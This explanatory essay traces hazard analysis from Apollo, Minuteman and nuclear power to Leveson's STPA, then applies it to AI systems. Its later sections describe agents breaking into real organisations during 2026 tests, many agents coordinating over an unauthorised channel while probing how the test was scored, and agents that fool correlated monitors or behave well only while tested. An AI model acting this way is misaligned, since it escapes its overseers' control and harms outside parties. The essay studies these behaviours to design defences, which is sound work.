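The Apollo 1 fire broke out on 27 January 1967, while the crew were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, and the hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. The rocket had no propellant in it, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. The Air Force's silo accidents had already shown how dangerous oxygen could be during a test.

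According to Leveson, NASA commissioned General Electric and other companies to write safety policies and procedures, and hired Jerome Lederer of the Flight Safety Foundation to run its safety work. Lederer modelled much of his programme on the Air Force and Department of Defense programmes. Many of the engineers and companies that had set up the military programmes also worked on the space programme and brought their methods with them.

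In 1968 Lederer wrote that system safety went beyond hardware and procedures to include the motivation of designers, the attitudes of top management and the effect of the law on accident investigations. Leveson thinks NASA later lost much of this. In her account, the agency went years without developing a major new crewed spacecraft, and reliability engineering replaced many of its system safety practices.

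### Did NASA drop its numbers because they looked bad?

According to a popular story, NASA calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, disliked the answer and stopped making such calculations. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* presents this as fact, stating that risk analysis gave "unacceptably pessimistic results", but NASA's own guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduces the story with the words "Legend has it".

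In one version of the story, the chance of success is below 5 per cent. In another, thirty astronauts would die for every three who returned, a chance of about 9 per cent for each crew. The story is plausible, but it is unproven because no calculation from the 1960s seems to be in circulation.

Even if this account is true, NASA may have dropped the estimates because it thought they were wrong. All nine Apollo crews that flew to the Moon came back. If each had had a 9 per cent chance of returning, the odds against that would have been more than a billion to one. The estimate was a poor guide to the finished spacecraft, though it may have described an early design that engineers later improved.

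*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of the two Space Shuttle disasters. It argues that designers assumed good engineering would make the Shuttle very safe, and so accepted an unnecessarily risky design. A serious risk estimate might well have led them to question that assumption. But the paper also attributes the *Challenger* disaster directly to a mistaken decision to launch, and a better estimate during design might not have changed that decision.

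In any case, NASA did not give up numbers for good. It later became NASA policy to use both qualitative and quantitative risk assessment.

### Boeing and commercial aircraft

After using fault trees on Minuteman, Boeing applied them to its airliners, this time including human error. Aircraft manufacturers then gained a strong reason to calculate probabilities in 1970, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely be "extremely improbable". In later guidance, this meant a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

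That figure comes from a short calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. If new aircraft were to do no worse, such faults could cause at most one accident in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

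Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis and on its assumptions about pilots.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed how much could depend on those assumptions. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. It had tested this in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. A fault tree can assign a probability to "pilot fails to respond", but that probability is unreliable if the test behind it was unrealistic.

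### Nuclear power

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen of MIT, brought fault trees into the public argument over nuclear power. Its analysts estimated the risk from two American reactors of different types. A single fault tree for a whole power station would have been unmanageable, so they combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works. The analysts then used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail.

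For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the chance of both is one in 100,000 per year. This assumes that whatever broke the pipe did not also damage the cooling. Using far larger trees, the study estimated the chance of a melted core at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The committee could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also found that the summary written for the public described the study poorly, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

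Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident improved the study's reputation, because its analysts had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most.

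The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981. Nuclear engineers learned fault tree analysis partly from David Haasl, one of the handbook's four authors, who had worked on Minuteman and had recognised the method's value at Boeing in 1963.

### Why software strained the old methods

Leveson came to the subject by chance in her first week as a computer science professor, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a torpedo problem he was struggling with, which he called "software safety". She writes that by about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers were working hard on safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents.

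Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break, because an analyst can give them a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs in the same state it does the same thing every time. When it causes an accident, it is usually because someone specified the wrong behaviour or did not foresee a situation, and a failure rate measured on a test bench does not describe such mistakes.

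Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a US Navy pilot who was ferrying missiles and carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed his instructions and the software had worked as specified, but apparently nobody had considered the two together.

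A second copy of a program does not protect against an error in that program the way a second pump might protect against a broken one, because both copies contain the error. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical guidance computers. Both ran a routine from the slower Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. They shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up.

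Leveson praises the Space Shuttle's flight software for having very few errors, which she attributes to careful specification, thorough testing and close supervision by NASA. But even reliable software is unsafe if its requirements are unsafe. She also doubts that engineers can test everything in modern machines, since a car now contains more than 100 million lines of code.

### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

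Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Every system has constraints it must not violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. People, organisations and machines enforce these constraints by giving commands and watching the results, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. The cause may be a broken component, but also conflicting instructions or a commander's wrong belief about the situation.

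Leveson applies the model to a 1994 accident in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Officials listed four main causes, including the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters and the failure of a radar aircraft's crew to intervene. Leveson looks at why these mistakes were possible and describes problems that replacing the pilots would not have corrected. The Army and Air Force received different versions of the daily flight orders, and the helicopter pilots had the wrong radio frequencies. The overall commander believed that the radar aircraft tracked the helicopters, because it had seemed to track them when he was aboard.

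STPA applies the same model before an accident. Leveson's book of 2011 describes two main steps that follow some preparation, but Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the whole process into four:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** Analysts decide what they want to prevent, identify the system states that could lead to it, and turn each hazard into a constraint.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back.
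3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Find the scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and change the design to prevent it.

### The water heater again

Bell's water heater example shows how the result of an STPA differs from a fault tree. Bell's tree combined a failed relief valve with a fault in the sensor, the controller or the gas valve. An STPA of the same heater might go as follows.

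The losses are injury and damage to the house. The hazard is a pressure higher than the tank can withstand, so the constraint is that the pressure must always stay below the tank's strength.

In the control structure, the controller opens and closes the gas valve based on the temperature the sensor reports. The owner sets the temperature and can turn off the gas. A plumber installs and tests the relief valve, which opens on its own when the pressure gets too high. The drawing already shows a weakness in the system, since nobody receives information between the plumber's visits about whether the relief valve still works.

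The third step gives a table. This one covers only two of the control actions.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller closes the gas valve | The water is at its limit and the gas stays on | No danger | The gas goes off after the pressure has become too high | The gas comes back on before the water has cooled |
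| Plumber tests the relief valve | The valve has stuck and nobody knows | No danger if done properly | The test comes years after the valve stuck | Not applicable |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the gas might stay on when the water is too hot. The sensor, the controller or the gas valve could be broken, as in Bell's tree. But the gas could also stay on with every part working. Suppose the sensor is near the bottom of the tank, where cold water enters. If people keep drawing small amounts of hot water, the sensor keeps detecting cold water and the controller keeps relighting the burner, while the water at the top keeps getting hotter.

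The relief valve might not release pressure because it had rusted shut, or because the owner had plugged it after it dripped. Scale from hard water could also clog the valve and coat the sensor. That would undermine Bell's multiplication of probabilities, because one cause would disable both the control and its backup.

The wording of the constraint matters too. In an example about a high-voltage cabinet, Leveson warns against requiring the power to be off "when the door is open", because the controller may lack information about the door's position. She instead requires the power to be off whenever the door is not closed. Similarly, the heater's controller should turn off the gas unless it has a reading that the water is below its limit, so that heating also stops if the sensor sends no signal.

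This analysis covers more causes than Bell's tree, but it takes longer, gives no probability, and shows less clearly that the relief valve is part of every combination that bursts the tank. An experienced analyst could add all the new causes to a fault tree, so STPA's advantage is mainly that its questions prompt people to think of them.

Those questions do not guarantee a complete answer. If the analyst had defined the hazard as "pressure above the normal limit", the analysis would not have covered a corroded tank that bursts at normal pressure.

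### Inadvertent launch in missile defence

One of STPA's first uses on a real system was to analyse accidental launch, the same hazard that the first fault tree covered. The American missile defence system combines radars, warning sensors, command centres and interceptors, many of them developed by separate programmes. Each programme did its own safety work, but joining their products created new risks. In 2005, according to Leveson, the Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways the combined system could launch an interceptor by mistake. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work.

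The analysts drew the control structure and filled in a worksheet for every command. They then read requirements, designs and test records, and interviewed developers, to find out whether each unsafe command was possible in the real system. The real findings are secret, so the paper uses a fictional interceptor system. The paper's examples concern "fire enable", a command from the fire control computer that allows a launch station to accept launch instructions. Leveson says the problems in the example resemble some the analysts found in the real system.

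- **Old tracks:** The computer sends "fire enable" only if an operator has authorised firing and the system is tracking an active target. Operators choose the rules that make a track inactive. If they switch off all the rules, old tracks stay active forever, and one mistaken authorisation sends the command with no threat present.
- **Tests:** Crews test the system with a simulated interceptor. When someone connects a live interceptor, there is a short delay before the fire control computer learns of it. During that delay, a test command could reach the live launch station.
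- **Order of messages:** The computer may enable firing and then cancel it because the target turns out to be friendly. The two commands travel by different channels, so the cancellation could arrive first and leave the station enabled.

The first two can happen without a broken part. The second would have been familiar to the Fletcher committee, whose engineers had worried in 1961 about removing Minuteman's safeguards for tests.

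Leveson reports that the study found paths to an inadvertent launch that earlier analyses had missed. According to Pereira and colleagues, managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan fixes for others. The paper does not state how many people did the work, how long it took, how many paths they found or which changes followed. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can be used on a very large system, but weak evidence of how much it achieves for the effort involved.

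The example also shows that STPA does not fit the usual way of writing requirements. The fictional specification requires an inadvertent launch to be "improbable". Removing the three scenarios would make such a launch less likely, but STPA cannot show that the remaining probability is low enough.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Most comparisons of STPA are with fault trees or with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the failure of single parts. The clearest experiment is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), which randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used all three methods to find software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They worked on paper so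 that the quality of software tools would not affect the result.

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified significantly more distinct requirements with STPA, but took longer. The result supports Leveson's claim that STPA draws attention to software. However, the experimenters measured effectiveness by counting requirements, which STPA naturally produces, whereas a fault tree is meant to produce combinations of faults. By this measure, ten minor requirements could also outscore a single requirement that prevents a fatal accident. The experiment doesn't show how professionals would perform, because the participants were 21 students with little or no experience.

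One comparison of STPA with fault trees used a Japanese spacecraft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. Engineers had already prepared fault trees to NASA's standards, because a collision could have killed the station's crew. Engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency then applied STPA. According to Leveson, they found every cause in the fault trees, along with others involving software and human error. Leveson and others also compared STPA with the standard safety assessment process for civil aircraft, applying both to a wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations.

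Results from outside Leveson's group are less uniform. Abbas, Wnuk and Höst, at Lund University in Sweden, applied STPA to a collision-avoidance system for cars and judged the method effective. When engineers at Lund later used FMEA on the same system, the two methods gave similar results.

Research published in 2025 has focused more on managing STPA's output than on testing STPA against other methods. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) warns that analysing a complex system such as a helicopter operation can yield up to a few thousand requirements, with no established way to rank them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) addresses the same problem at an earlier step, using electric vertical-takeoff aircraft as its case. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes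 using language models for some of the repetitive work. No controlled comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the Stuttgart experiment remains unusually important for its size.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that STPA supplies no probabilities. An engineer with 2,000 requirements and money for 200 needs some way to choose, and a regulator may demand a figure. Leveson replies that nobody has a meaningful probability for a design error, and that anyone who knew enough about an error to calculate its probability could remove it instead. She adds that an overall probability that leaves out software and management can make people complacent.

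Her reply is convincing for design errors but less so for physical parts. Relief valves rust, and engineers cannot design all rust away, so they need to know how often to test the valves. Bell's formulas helped them work this out. Analysts can use the two methods together, finding scenarios with STPA and using fault trees to calculate the probability of those that depend on measurable failures. Where no good figures exist, they can rank scenarios by the severity of the harm and by how many safeguards remain.

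Another objection is that the result depends on the analyst, a complaint that advocates of STPA also make about fault trees. Pereira and colleagues write that a fault tree gives no help in deciding which events to include, whereas their worksheets prompt the analyst and the work is complete once every control action has been examined. This is an advantage, but completeness means only that the analyst has worked through the diagram. If the diagram omits someone, such as a plumber, the analysis will not consider what happens when that person does not come. Researchers could measure how much depends on the analyst by giving several teams the same system and comparing their findings.

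The method's advocates have also carried out many of its evaluations. Leveson took part in the wheel brake comparison, and colleagues at MIT helped with the Japanese one. She dedicated her book in part to Grady Lee, who co-wrote the missile defence paper. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she claims that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. A few favourable comparisons cannot establish that for every system and analyst.

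The reported findings could still be true, since it often takes an expert to use a new method well. The *Primer* also fairly replies that few of the older techniques have been scientifically evaluated either. But that is a reason to test all of them, and a method that finds more causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

Evidence about accidents is more relevant to engineers, but rarer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to look for defects that could interrupt the company's services. They concluded that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But they made that judgement after the incidents, when it was easier to see which defects mattered. A stronger test would have two teams analyse a new system with different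 methods, seal their findings, and compare them with what went wrong over the following years.

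## What can these methods do for AI systems?

Since 2023, researchers have applied STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method based on systems theory, to medical software, image generators and AI agents that write code. Most of these studies ended with a list of possible hazards, and hardly any reported a change to a working system. The methods look most useful for analysing the people, networks and rules around an AI model, but they help much less in predicting how the model itself will behave.

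### Safety outside the model

Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system consists of software, the people who use it and the institutions that govern it. He bases his argument on seven lessons from Leveson. He thinks an analyst who looks only at the software will miss hazards that no change to the software could remove.

One of his examples is a program that predicts criminal activity. Engineers can adjust it until its predictions show no measurable bias. But if police officers still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version of the program, and the bias returns.

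Another example is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla in Autopilot mode did not brake for a truck crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that the car's design let a driver stop paying attention for long periods and that its automation could not identify a crossing truck. Dobbe would turn this finding into a constraint that the car must either detect such a truck or use its vision system only where missing one cannot cause a crash.

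Dobbe's example from government is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. In control terms, the system could set off action against a family, but it had no model of what a false accusation would do to them and no safeguard against one. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, but those it still accused would have been just as badly off unless they had a way to contest the decision. Dobbe analysed these cases after the harm had come to light, so they are better evidence that the approach can explain accidents than that it can predict them.

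Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to two definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 review of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It also defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe thinks confuses safety with reliability. Highly accurate facial recognition can help someone persecute a minority, whereas a weather model used in aviation can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

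Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because engineers can state safety goals only for a particular use, while developers sell a general-purpose model for almost any use. He thinks simpler models will often be the more logical choice for safety-critical work. He credits the survey with recognising the need for system safety, but complains that its summary omits this.

His argument shows that tests of a model alone cannot establish that a system is safe, but those tests still matter. Engineers need to know whether a relief valve opens, even though a working valve does not establish that the whole system is safe.

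### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing its meaning. They contrast the companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's scheme, a society decides how much risk to tolerate, and technical experts only measure it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

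Engineers turn such limits into requirements for equipment. For example, industry uses four "safety integrity levels" for protective functions. A function at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and one at the highest level at most one time in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. The frameworks instead promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe.

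Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about safety cases. In established practice, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It shows that the system meets a limit somebody else has already set. They say Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to set the limit, which lets a company choose its own. They also object that companies have replaced hazard analysis with tests of general capabilities. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design under particular rules and have no test for vehicles in general.

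This history presents the older practice more favourably than the missile record supports. The Fletcher committee distrusted the Air Force's limits on accidental launch, and the public never voted on them. Still, the officials who accept a weapon's risk under MIL-STD-882 do not work for its manufacturer. An AI company that sets its own risk limit, tests its own model and decides to release it does not need approval from any such outsider.

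A numerical limit would also be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. This is feasible for a network switch, but nobody knows beforehand what real use of a general-purpose model will look like. Dobbe, following Leveson, prefers to express safety as constraints instead of probabilities. The two critiques of AI practice therefore differ on the remedy, although both recommend that companies analyse the hazards of a specific use.

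### The case for studying the model itself

An AI agent, unlike a relay in a missile, might look for a way around a safety switch. Engineers therefore need to study what models can do and what goals they pursue to tell whether the controls around an agent are strong enough. Analysts who study whole systems need the same knowledge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes among its hazards a mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual capabilities. Checking for that mismatch requires measuring the capabilities.

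Some researchers combine the two approaches in what they call AI control. They assume that a model may be trying to deceive its operators, and design safeguards that should hold even if it is. Simon Mylius writes about AI control in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The Fletcher committee reasoned similarly when it considered what one disloyal person could do inside a silo.

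Khlaaf and Myers West regard much of the concern about autonomous models as speculative and impossible to verify, but events in 2026 have weakened that objection. In July, Anadolu Agency reported a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on a similar attack by agents from OpenAI. Hundreds of agents joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

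These incidents also support Dobbe's argument. The models behaved troublingly, but there were also faults outside them, since Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and OpenAI's isolation failed. A less capable model might not have found the openings, but closing the network properly might have stopped a more capable one too.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, take a middle position. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of older safety engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would accept correction and what would happen if it could change its own code. But their search ended in November 2023 and largely left out preprints, company research and online forums, so their review probably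 undercounts work on models' goals, some of which appears mainly there.

### What the hazard analyses found

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and the older method FMEA to software that generates images from written descriptions. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built or evaluated such software. They analysed how developers prepare the training data, how developers connect the model to other models, and how artists use the result. Applying one method to one of these stages took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The analyses produced a set of possible failures, unsafe commands and safety requirements, which the researchers call illustrative.

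*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) later applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch program that warns of blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses, and, again, image-generating software. The basic steps of STPA carried over, but the researchers had to adapt some of them. For example, the infection warning had no fixed place in the control diagram, as a component ordinarily would. If doctors may ignore the warning, it is only feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls them.

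They also found a kind of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a model's abilities change after retraining or an update while the safeguards stay the same. Change control dealt with part of this problem on the missiles, but retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The study produced guidelines for other analysts but does not describe any resulting change to the three systems.

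Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent it does not fully trust for its own research. He started from a published sketch of a safety case for preventing the agent from sending out secret code. His analysis added causes that involve people and management as well as software. Staff might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure, an auditor might come to trust the agent too much, or a command to erase the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking. He selected four unsafe actions to explore as a demonstration.

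He also shows how STPA could supply the structure of a safety case. The top claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. The claims below it are that the company has prevented each unacceptable loss, then each hazard that could lead to the loss, and so on down to individual scenarios. The lowest level is evidence that a safeguard deals with each scenario. If the company later replaces a safeguard, its staff can trace which claims have lost their support. This makes the safety case easier to maintain, but it will still omit any scenario that the analysts missed.

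Carlucci and colleagues made the most detailed study of how an AI company might lose control of agents that write its software. They invented a typical company from public documents and compared three methods. A review of published safety frameworks found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, one person or team had authority to expand the use of a model, but the documents named nobody with authority to reduce it. The researchers could see only public documents, so the companies may have someone with that authority.

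STPA drew attention to timing. In one scenario, the safety staff correctly decide to stop an agent, but approval takes so long that the harm is already done. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident without any part failing. The FRAM analysis suggested that several safeguards could weaken together. As agents write more code, reviewers have less time for each change, staff grant more exceptions, and someone turns off alarms that have never caught anything. Each of these decisions reduces the margin of safety, even though it may seem reasonable.

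The researchers had no operational data, so they present these findings as candidates for companies to check. They also discarded two scenarios, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. Reporting the discarded scenarios is useful because it shows that the method can be used to rule hazards out, without which its users would soon have too many to review.

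Several other studies from 2026 adapt STPA without yet showing that it prevents harm:

- *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for controllers that learn by trial and error.
- *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find constraints and then enforcing them with limits on where an agent's data may flow.
- *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how people with a stake in public-sector algorithms can help to map the system before an STPA.

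*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closest to changing a system. It describes a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The analysts found, for example, that someone could email a report with unresolved errors. They derived a safety constraint for the tool from each hazard, which goes further than listing hazards. However, they were examining their own product, and a constraint is useful only if it works in practice.

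Numerical risk assessment has made more progress with criminal hacking than with loss of control. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the organisation SaferAI breaks a cyberattack into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them. A standard catalogue of attack methods and decades of records help with the estimates. There is no agreed list of steps for loss of control, and no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate. The test incidents of 2026 provide a few examples of smaller failures, but a rate calculated from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

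### An agent on test with a contractor

The following illustrative STPA draws on the incidents of July and August 2026 in general terms but does not reconstruct any of them. A developer has hired an outside contractor to find out how well a new agent can break into computers. The contractor has built a practice network with invented companies as targets.

The losses to prevent are damage to real organisations and loss of control over the agent. The hazard is that the agent can act on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The constraint is therefore that the agent must reach only computers on an agreed list. If it reaches any other, someone must stop it before it does damage.

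In the control structure, the developer supplies the model and tells the contractor which of the model's usual safeguards are switched off. The contractor sets the task, configures the network, and starts and stops the agent. The agent's activity records go to the contractor, who sends a report to the developer. Drawing this structure already reveals that a real organisation under attack would have no way of knowing whom to call, even though it would probably notice the attack before anyone else.

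| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor blocks the network's links to the internet | The agent can reach real computers | The block contains an exception that nobody recorded | The block comes after the agent has started | Someone lifts the block to install software and forgets to restore it |
| Contractor stops the agent | The attack on a real organisation continues | Stopping leaves a real system half altered | The order comes after the damage | Someone restarts the agent before finding out how it escaped |
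| Developer describes the model and its missing safeguards | The contractor prepares for a weaker agent | The description is wrong | The description arrives during the test | The contractor relies on it after the developer has changed the model |

The last step is to ask how these things could happen. The block might be missing because the developer and the contractor each thought the other was responsible for it. Nothing would have broken, and each company could have followed its own procedures. Problems of this kind went unnoticed between contractors on Atlas and Titan.

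The agent might also follow its instructions exactly. If those instructions describe every company on the network as imaginary, but the network has an open link, the agent has no reliable way to tell a real company from an invented one. The stop order might come late because staff review the records only every half hour. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 180 commands between reviews.

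The order of preference in MIL-STD-882 suggests some remedies. The best is a network with no outside connection, with any necessary software copied onto it beforehand. If the test requires a connection, a gate the agent cannot alter could pass traffic only to listed addresses. Alarms should go to named people at both companies. A written agreement should state who is responsible for blocking outside access. Before the agent starts, someone should try to reach an outside computer from the practice network, which is an inexpensive check, like testing a silo lift with ballast.

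The gate should close whenever it loses contact with the people monitoring the test. Minuteman's Launch Enable System defaulted to armed when it failed, so that an enemy could not disable it, but a test that stops by mistake only loses time. An agent that interfered with the monitoring would also shut off its own connection.

This analysis still has a serious weakness, because its diagram contains only one agent. According to METR, about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. An analyst who drew a single box labelled "agent" would have had no reason to ask whether the agents could communicate.

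### Where the missile comparison fails

The differences between a missile and an AI system affect some methods more than others. Bell's engineers could build a fault tree because Minuteman consisted of parts they understood, many with known failure rates. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, and its developers cannot work out that behaviour from a drawing. They can measure its error rate on test tasks, but the rate depends on which tasks they use. If a model handles every ordinary task correctly and fails at every unusual one, a test in which one task in 100 is unusual will show an error rate of 1 per cent, while a customer whose tasks are half unusual will see a rate of 50 per cent.

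A fault tree can still cover the network gate, the alarms and the power supply, but giving the model a fixed failure rate and using it to calculate a total for the whole system does not work. Carlucci and colleagues reject fault trees more broadly because they consider the method suited to broken parts and clear triggering events. This goes a little too far, since an analyst can write "approval comes too late" in a fault tree as easily as "relay sticks", although an analyst using STPA is more likely to think of the late approval.

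Change control also applies to AI, as long as developers treat each new model as a new design. Otherwise, as Carlucci and colleagues describe, a company could replace its agent overnight with a more capable one while its monitoring remains adjusted to the old one. The danger is greatest if staff begin using the model before testing is complete, much as missiles went into silos under concurrency before engineers had corrected them.

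Fault calculations for missiles also assumed that nothing was deliberately combining faults. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action only once in 10,000. But if an agent has learned to choose actions that one monitor always misses, and the other monitor misses half of those, half of its harmful actions will get through, 5,000 times as many as the calculation predicted. Unlike a relay, an agent that adapts to its tests can also behave well during them and differently afterwards.

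Multiplying failure probabilities is unsafe when an agent may be working against its safeguards. FRAM has a similar limit, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The measures against unauthorised launch are a better model, because their designers expected someone to try to get around them. Isolation, two-person control and codes that no single person knows can all work even if the people they restrain behave badly. STPA can help analysts find where to put such barriers if their scenarios include deliberate evasion.

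A missile also has one mission, so engineers could list nearly everything a crew might do with it, including lowering it again. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882 is therefore hard to apply, because it requires the probability of an accident over the life of an item, and that depends on what people use the item for. An operating hazard analysis still works for one deployment, such as an agent that sorts a hospital's appointments and can do nothing else. Rismani and colleagues limited their analysis of the picture-making software in this way, to making and publishing a storyboard for a video. A company would have to repeat the work for each important use, and prevent uses it had not analysed.

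The last difference is that the Air Force could write system safety into its contracts, while AI companies compete for many customers and mostly write their own safety rules. A company that delays a model for a hazard analysis may lose business to one that does not. The methods for finding hazards work equally well when there are many customers, but the requirement that a contractor bring serious hazards to the buyer does not.

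Contracts could restore part of it. A hospital or a defence ministry can require a hazard analysis before it buys an AI system, and a developer can require one from a contractor that tests its agents. California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks, but Carlucci and colleagues think a published framework cannot show whether safeguards still work months later. They propose that developers give detailed operating records to an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries. The records would include how long staff take to respond to an alarm and how many exceptions to the rules are in force.

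Companies could also agree on common definitions, as Minuteman's contractors had to. Mylius suggests that they do so through an independent body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and that each company start with a small trial. One or two people would analyse a single threat, record how long it took, and compare their findings with what the company's existing methods had found. A trial on a real system would show whether the analysis had found anything worth fixing, which most published analyses cannot show.
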